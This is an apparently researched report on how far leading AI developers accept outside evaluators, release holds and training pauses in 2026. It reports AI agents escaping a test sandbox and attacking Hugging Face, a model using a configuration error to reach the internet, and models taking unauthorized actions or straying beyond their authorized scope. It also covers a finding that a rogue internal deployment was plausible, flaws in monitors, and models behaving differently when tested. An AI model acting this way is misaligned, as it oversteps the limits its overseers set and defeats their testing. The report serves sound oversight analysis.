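# Would a leading AI developer accept outside testing and shared release rules?

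## What would a leading developer be agreeing to?

A leading AI developer is a company whose best model is the most capable in existence, or close to it. At the end of 2026 these are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and xAI behind by amounts that depend on the measure. These companies train large general-purpose models, sell access to them, and increasingly use them to help build the next ones. Their willingness to accept outside limits on how they test, release or develop models matters because they hold so much of the money and the knowledge. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Investment covers much more than research, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the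 gap is very wide. Segal adds that the leading companies understand what they are building better than the regulators do. Governments can still legislate, but in practice most limits would need some cooperation from the companies.

Several of the companies' later commitments respond to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a security test with about 1,200 AI agents, programs in which a model pursues a task on its own using software tools. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model. The agents escaped their isolated environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In a legal review, the law firm Holland & Knight describes the incident as the first confirmed case of a leading AI company losing control of one of its models during a formal test. OpenAI paused some of its training and slowed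 other work. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack when he called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

### Five degrees of constraint

Publishing a report and delaying a product are very different concessions, though a developer can describe both as accepting oversight in a press release. Sorting concessions by how much control the developer gives up makes the differences clearer.

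1. Disclosure: the developer publishes information about its models or practices. Example: OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's own account of a new model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards.
2. Access: people whom the developer does not employ examine a model or the developer's practices (external testing). Example: Anthropic's promise to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to its models, training and safety practices.
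3. Verdict: the outsiders publish what they conclude, and the developer cannot edit or suppress it. Example: an evaluator announces in launch week that a model's safeguards failed its tests.
4. A say over release: a model goes out only if it meets a condition, fixed in advance, that the developer cannot waive by itself. Example: a model that can break into software unaided at a stated success rate stays unreleased until an outside body certifies its safety.
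5. A limit on pace: the developer builds capability more slowly than it could. Example: a cap on the computing power that goes into a training run.

The order reflects how much control a developer would lose, not how much safety would improve, and a frank disclosure could do more good than a badly designed cap. Disclosure can also prepare the ground for something stronger, because nobody can enforce a limit on pace without an agreed way to measure it. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better), asked other developers to do the same, and proposed the figure as a measure for pacing.

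A developer may also restrict its own releases heavily without giving outsiders any say in them. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. The restriction presumably reduces sales, but if OpenAI alone chose it and can lift it, outsiders have gained no say over the release.

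### Alone, in pairs or all together

A developer can make a promise on its own, as Anthropic did when it announced its embedded evaluators without waiting for the rest of the industry. But the developer can withdraw such a promise just as freely, and the promise does not bind its rivals.

In a two-party agreement, each side has to do its part only if the other does. The parties might be a developer and a government, or two developers that each agree to hold back a new model until the same evaluator has examined it. The agreement doesn't bind anyone else. If Anthropic and OpenAI made such a pact, Google could release a model while theirs were being held back, and both companies would know that when they signed.

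The strongest form of multilateral rule is a common rule, a single limit that binds every competing developer at once. It removes the fear that a competitor will use the delay to get ahead, but it is also the hardest to arrange. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei's proposal starts with evaluators that one company can admit on its own, moves to safety checkpoints and development limits that companies in democratic countries would share, and ends with an agreement that would include non-democratic governments and require international inspection.

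How many developers a shared rule has to cover depends on how closely the others trail the leaders. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, found that every model that has set the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026. So the American companies could perhaps agree among themselves to hold back for a couple of months without losing first place to a Chinese developer. If they held back for a year, they would probably lose it unless the Chinese developers slowed down too.

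### Three things that "accept" can mean

A company can accept a rule by signing it. Signing is public and quick, and at the moment of signature it usually costs little.

A leading developer can comply with a release rule when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Suppose the rule requires six more weeks of testing, the model is finished, and a competitor launched a better one yesterday. Observers can learn much about how firmly the company holds to the rule only in cases like this. A developer that has kept a rule for a year without it ever delaying anything has not yet shown that it will comply at a disadvantage. OpenAI's pause after the July attack did set the company back, but OpenAI itself decided to pause its own training. The pause is therefore some evidence of the company's willingness to accept a setback, but weaker evidence of its willingness to accept one because outsiders require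 it.

The hardest form of acceptance is staying in the agreement when the balance of power changes. A developer in third place may sign gladly because the rule slows the two ahead of it, but two years later it may be first and the one slowed most. Or a leader that had time to wait may fall behind and feel that it no longer does. Nobody can observe this kind of acceptance until the ranking changes, which happens often among AI developers.

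### Who is ahead, and is anyone dominant?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024, and between then and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4's, at a little over three months.

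Those figures track changes of model, but any agreement would be with a company. In Epoch AI's table of record-holders, eight of the 17 changes were OpenAI replacing its own model with a newer one, and the other nine passed the lead to a different company. OpenAI led for about 80% of the whole period, including three unbroken runs of roughly six to seven months each. The lead looks much steadier by company than "seven weeks" suggests, although it still changed hands about once a quarter.

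Many of the lead changes were also by tiny margins. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 162.5 points against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for each score extends roughly three points either way.

In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 166, was nearer the top than any Google model since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against a previous high of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a five-point jump equals about four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, and Epoch AI's index has it level with Fable 5.2, according to thezvi in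 *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Other measures rank the models differently. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score, Fable 5.2 leads with 65, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Opus 5.5 at 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting; thezvi notes that it also scores 62 at the next setting down. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their test of high-value professional work but call it bad at software engineering. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, Google held the top two places in the week before GPT-6.2 came out, with Meta third and Anthropic fourth, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese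 technology site IT之家. Arena votes measure what users like rather than capability, but a company that wanted to deny being the leader could cite them.

Anthropic and OpenAI lead by most capability measures, with Google very close behind. None of them is dominant in the sense of holding a lead that rivals cannot soon close. The closest example on record is GPT-4, which led for a year. Anthropic's large jump in November gave it a lead of about a week.

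These rankings call for serious caution because they cover only models that outsiders can test. Developers keep others to themselves, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of July's agents, so a company could be further ahead than anyone outside knows. The essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, posted on the forum LessWrong, considers an extreme case in which a company becomes so powerful that no rival or coalition of rivals can constrain it. This would happen if the company passed a self-sustaining threshold of power before the actors it threatens could recognize the danger, coordinate and respond. According to the essay, the others combined are still stronger than Anthropic, but this could change before an effective coalition forms. The essay does not say where the threshold lies, which makes its warning hard to test, but it suggests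 watching revenue growth, which benchmark scores leave out.

### Why companies that want restraint may still not get it

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has simple models of the difficulty. In one, two developers each have a new model that needs three more months of safety testing, and each can wait or rush. The table shows one developer's payoffs in invented units, where more is better. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

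| Game | Own choice | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Rush | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game | Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance game | Rush | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. Both therefore rush and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 by waiting. Trust does not help, because a developer that was certain its rival would wait would still do better by rushing.

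The assurance game differs in a single number. Rushing while the rival waits now yields 2 instead of 4, perhaps because rushing risks an accident that would badly hurt the company. Each side now prefers to wait if the other does, but still prefers to rush if the other rushes, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that the rival waits, waiting yields 3*p* on average and rushing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Waiting is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If being the only one to wait yields −2 instead of 0, the developer needs to be more than 75% sure that its rival will wait. Outside evaluators could therefore matter even without any power to punish, because they can give each company grounds for believing that the other is waiting.

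Developers' public statements cannot show which game they are in. In both games everyone prefers joint waiting to joint rushing, so a chief executive in either one could sincerely call for the whole industry to slow down. A company's behavior when its rivals are already holding back would be better evidence. The game may also depend on how much a measure constrains developers. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, which suggests that it saw no dilemma about access. For shared limits on development, however, Amodei asks for coordination and government help.

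A commitment problem arises when others don't believe a promise because whoever makes it will later gain by breaking it. Imagine that the third-placed developer signs a rule under which any record-setting model must spend three months with outside testers. It sets no records, so the rule doesn't yet affect it, and it may sincerely intend to comply. Then it trains a model that would put it first, and it now has a reason to break the rule. Its competitors can foresee this while the rule is still a draft, and they may refuse to bind themselves in exchange for a promise they expect it to break. This can happen even if every company would be content to comply at present. AI developers may face this situation soon after signing, since the lead passed to a different company nine times between February 2024 and June 2026.

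## What outside testing have the leading developers accepted?

Developers have accepted testing more readily than any other limit that outsiders have asked for. Testing is a small burden because an evaluator needs a few weeks with the model and some staff time, and the company can usually release the model whatever the evaluator finds. Developers first formally promised to allow it in 2023. Evaluators have since gained much deeper access, and some can now publish findings that a company dislikes, but the developer alone still decides whether to release a model.

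### Early promises and the EU Code

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly through independent experts. They set no standard for the tests and agreed to no penalty for skipping them. No comprehensive federal law followed, and each company arranged outside testing on its own terms.

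At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. On outside scrutiny, they agreed only to explain how external actors took part in assessing those risks, "if at all," so a company could keep the promise without allowing any outside testing. The promise did lead to a good deal of disclosure. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, lists frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on its *Updates* page.

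In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI made more concrete agreements, each promising the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already promised the institute early access to the company's next model, as The Decoder reported. The institute and its British counterpart tested models from both companies later that year. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it kept testing the two companies' models. OpenAI listed both governments' institutes among its outside testers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI added that testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the candidates for launch. But it also wrote that it reports outside findings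 in its system cards "where possible and relevant," which leaves it a lot of discretion over which findings to include.

Unlike these promises, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is tied to a law. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, while others have to show it some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter contains the provisions on outside evaluators, so xAI accepted the same testing provisions as the full signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

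The Code is vague, however, about what those evaluators may demand. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who propose a common way of describing evaluators' access, point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. Each signatory therefore starts by interpreting the word for itself. OpenAI has since written a framework for its European and Californian duties that covers released models and, in some cases, models it uses only internally.

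### From testing models to examining companies

Outside testing usually means a short examination of one model just before release. OpenAI says it began this practice with GPT-4, and it had outside groups examine GPT-5 for traits including deception, hacking skill and the ability to work alone for long periods. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it good access but kept control over what it could publish. METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

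Many evaluators get less than METR did. According to Charnock and colleagues, they often get little time, limited information and limited access to the model. Testing a model before release is also too late for some risks. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had not released.

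One response is to examine the company instead of the product. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participant gave METR its most capable internal model, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names the participants as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a set of agents running without human knowledge. It published this in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The four companies let METR investigate and publish an alarming conclusion, but the arrangement did not oblige them to act on it.

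xAI did not take part in that report. It does appear, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in METR's *Featured Research* among the companies that have given METR access and tokens, which are units of model use.

Anthropic also has METR review its risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research and development, the danger that models take over or greatly speed up the work of building AI. METR published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. In November, Anthropic published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but, unlike the company, thought they had plausibly crossed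 Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a kind of disagreement that developers seldom let outsiders make public.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results, according to OpenAI. Anthropic argues that such exchanges help because no single research team can explore all the useful test designs, VentureBeat reports. A competitor also has a motive to look hard for faults. But the models were already on sale, so neither company risked delaying a release by taking part.

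### Embedded evaluators: the promise

On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, as the first part of his plan for pacing. Altman made a matching promise the same day. He said independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

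Within a week more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such arrangements credible. It welcomes public statements by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and sets five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and does not tie their pay to their findings.
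2. Each developer embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them make their disagreements known.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect a short list of interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
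4. The company cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding continues if they reach them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. The exceptions cover data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter sets a specific standard for judging developers. Without it, "employee-like" access could mean the access given to a senior safety researcher or to a new hire in another department.

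### Embedded evaluators: the terms

Anthropic started with the outside evaluator METR. By October 15, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (a model's internal design) remain off limits.

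These terms came out of a negotiation. CNA notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. CNA also notes that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR's terms are the best Anthropic offers. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and reports early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

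The ban on sharing architecture details with outside evaluators goes beyond the exceptions in the forum's fifth condition, unless Anthropic also keeps these details from its own risk assessors. The ban could matter a great deal because some possible designs would make a model's reasoning much harder for people to follow, and an evaluator who cannot see the design may learn of the problem late.

OpenAI had already tried outside testing on a small scale. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, using OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report,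 and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, at length. Depending on the task, assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use," such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Their jobs differ:

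- Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns by trial and reward). Within that run it sets its own priorities. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a further test of the monitoring system.
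- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes this part of the program.
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models during training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its results, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

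Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer pilot. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo gets access only to agreed models, periods and claims, and only to employees OpenAI has authorized, though it can suggest names.

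Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If no log shows this and OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined and that Apollo's own conclusions are weaker as a result. That disclosure is much better than none, but readers would not learn that the monitor was off.

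### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

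OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defense of a pilot, but it does not show that the company met its September promise, because access limited to approved colleagues and agreed subjects is nothing like an employee's access. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, welcomes the program as credible, voluntary work but concludes that it falls short of what Altman pledged. He also notes that OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under a White House agreement and did not mention Altman's pledge. He reads this as a sign that the company may be retreating to the weaker commitment, but hopes the pilot will be a step toward the stronger one.

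Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise in its work with one evaluator, while OpenAI has worked with more organizations on narrower terms. No tester can stop a release under the main arrangements on record.

| Developer | Tester | Access given | Who may publish | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside testers of o3, 2025 | Early versions and launch candidates | OpenAI reports findings "where possible and relevant" | OpenAI |
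| OpenAI and Anthropic | Each other, 2025 | Publicly released models | Each company | Models already on sale |
| OpenAI | METR, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | METR, once OpenAI approves | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | METR, early 2026 | Best internal models and non-public information | METR; companies approve non-public details | Each company |
| Anthropic | METR, from October 2026 | Roughly that of risk assessment staff, without architecture | METR, subject to redactions it can challenge | Anthropic |
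| Anthropic | SecureBio, 2026 | One chapter of a risk report | SecureBio, once Anthropic approves | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, from November 2026 | Agreed models, claims, periods and staff | Apollo, subject to redactions and confirmation of staff remarks | OpenAI |

### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The dispute over why they were fired matters for outside testing because evaluators depend on what employees feel free to tell them.

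OpenAI says that an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model architectures to an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times. Security officers who examined the researchers' phones saw that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with that person. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

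The researchers call these reasons a pretext. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only orally, and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They had also been warning inside the company about new architectures that would make models harder to monitor.

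OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Mowshowitz observes that most outside commentators side with the researchers, but he attributes this to OpenAI's track record, which is not evidence about this case. People also use disappearing messages for innocent reasons, so their use here doesn't settle the question either.

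Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut off METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), but in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR. The researchers' fear of a chilling effect is harder to dismiss. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who saw colleagues fired over contact with an evaluator, without knowing what was allowed, will probably say less to the next evaluator. Clear written rules about what staff may share would help both sides. Anthropic has partly done this by telling employees to share information with METR except in listed categories.

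### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under the accord, Meta and xAI made the same commitment on outside assessment as the three leading developers, which the separate September pledges had not achieved.

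The signatories of the White House AI accord agreed to four layers of control, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will do the same. An independent committee of the board will receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

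The Accord does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six companies could hire six auditors who measure different things. None of the four layers requires publishing an auditor's findings or withholding a model that fails. The auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended," so a company could pass even if the design of its controls is too weak. The signatories do promise to meet and develop standards, and they accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

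On December 3 officials met the companies and set dates, CNA (2026) reports. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day. The dates make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can see in January whether a company has named an auditor, but they don't make it enforceable. A company could also meet every deadline while showing its auditor very little.

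### Who pays, and what access cannot supply

An auditor hired by a company can lose the contract. METR avoids this risk by taking no payment for its evaluations and relying on donations, although AI companies give it access and tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. This funding protects METR from financial punishment by a developer, but METR could still lose the access that embedded evaluators need to do their work and that only developers can give.

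Other evaluators do take money from the industry. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays some assessors in cash or subsidized computing power and says that payment never depends on results. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture's main business is helping companies and governments use AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which may be very useful for safety but is not much of a check on the company.

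Even an honest evaluator with good access can produce weak evidence. A test's result depends on the model and on the tools, time and computing budget it gets. OpenAI makes this point in its advice on evaluation reports, and argues that a report should state what claim the test was set up to support. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR detected and treated problem cases. Some tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it is capable of, and OpenAI (2026) warns that these tests do not show how the public version ordinarily behaves. Testing can also create risks. In two such tests by outside partners, the model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries.

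Models may also detect when they are being tested. UA.News mentions earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI that found models can behave differently when they do. A clean result may therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it recognized the test, and giving evaluators more office space will not help them determine which. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

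It is difficult to repeat a test, or even check its reasoning, when the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on about eleven weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it.

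Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He also said that this project was separate from the embedded program, whose terms allow only narrower redactions. But his argument will apply there too, because the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is often a description of how, which a competitor could use. When that description is redacted, readers have to rely on METR's judgment, including any competitor deciding whether to slow down.

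## What limits on release and pace have they accepted?

A developer that slows down gives its competitors time to catch up or pull ahead, which is usually a much bigger sacrifice than admitting evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless held back several models in 2026 and paused some of their training for weeks. They made these decisions themselves, including when to start again. Both now say they want limits that bind the whole industry, but they disagree about who should set them.

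### Models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave the model only to selected organizations that would use it for defense, so they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar.

OpenAI faced much the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its own rules for dangerous models, the Preparedness Framework. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert judgment. OpenAI delayed the release, and a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*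 (2026). That wording suggests the government had not ordered the delay.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that on September 1 OpenAI confirmed the critical rating, its first, and limited Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. The group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI would not name the companies. OpenAI will decide when to give more people access. By September 1, the pauses had delayed Astra by some weeks. The restriction probably cost OpenAI much less than the delay, because it could still sell the rest of the model's features.

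Later that month OpenAI withheld a whole model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. According to Moveable Feed's newsletter *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), internal researchers raised the concerns. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon after, on November 17.

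Anthropic's broadest restriction is a pause on the general release of new frontier models, which Amodei made public on November 30 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is to last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier and was at or near the top of most rankings. Such a pause is easiest for a company that has just launched a strong product, and it will be harder to maintain if OpenAI or Google releases something clearly better in the meantime.

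### Training stopped and restarted

OpenAI first paused work after the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually restored the work. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. A larger run stayed on hold until August 28, when OpenAI restarted it under new security requirements.

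Another pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

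OpenAI described all this in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, three weeks after the restart. OpenAI's own agents had tested the defenses, and the company itself had judged the repairs sufficient. METR and Redwood Research had found separate flaws in OpenAI's monitoring but had not verified the fixes OpenAI reported for those flaws.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks over the summer. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, and in one of them Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions.

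In November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data). No incident prompted this further delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, according to Amodei, Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a copy, and to improve the model's alignment. Anthropic will wait longer if the work isn't good enough by January.

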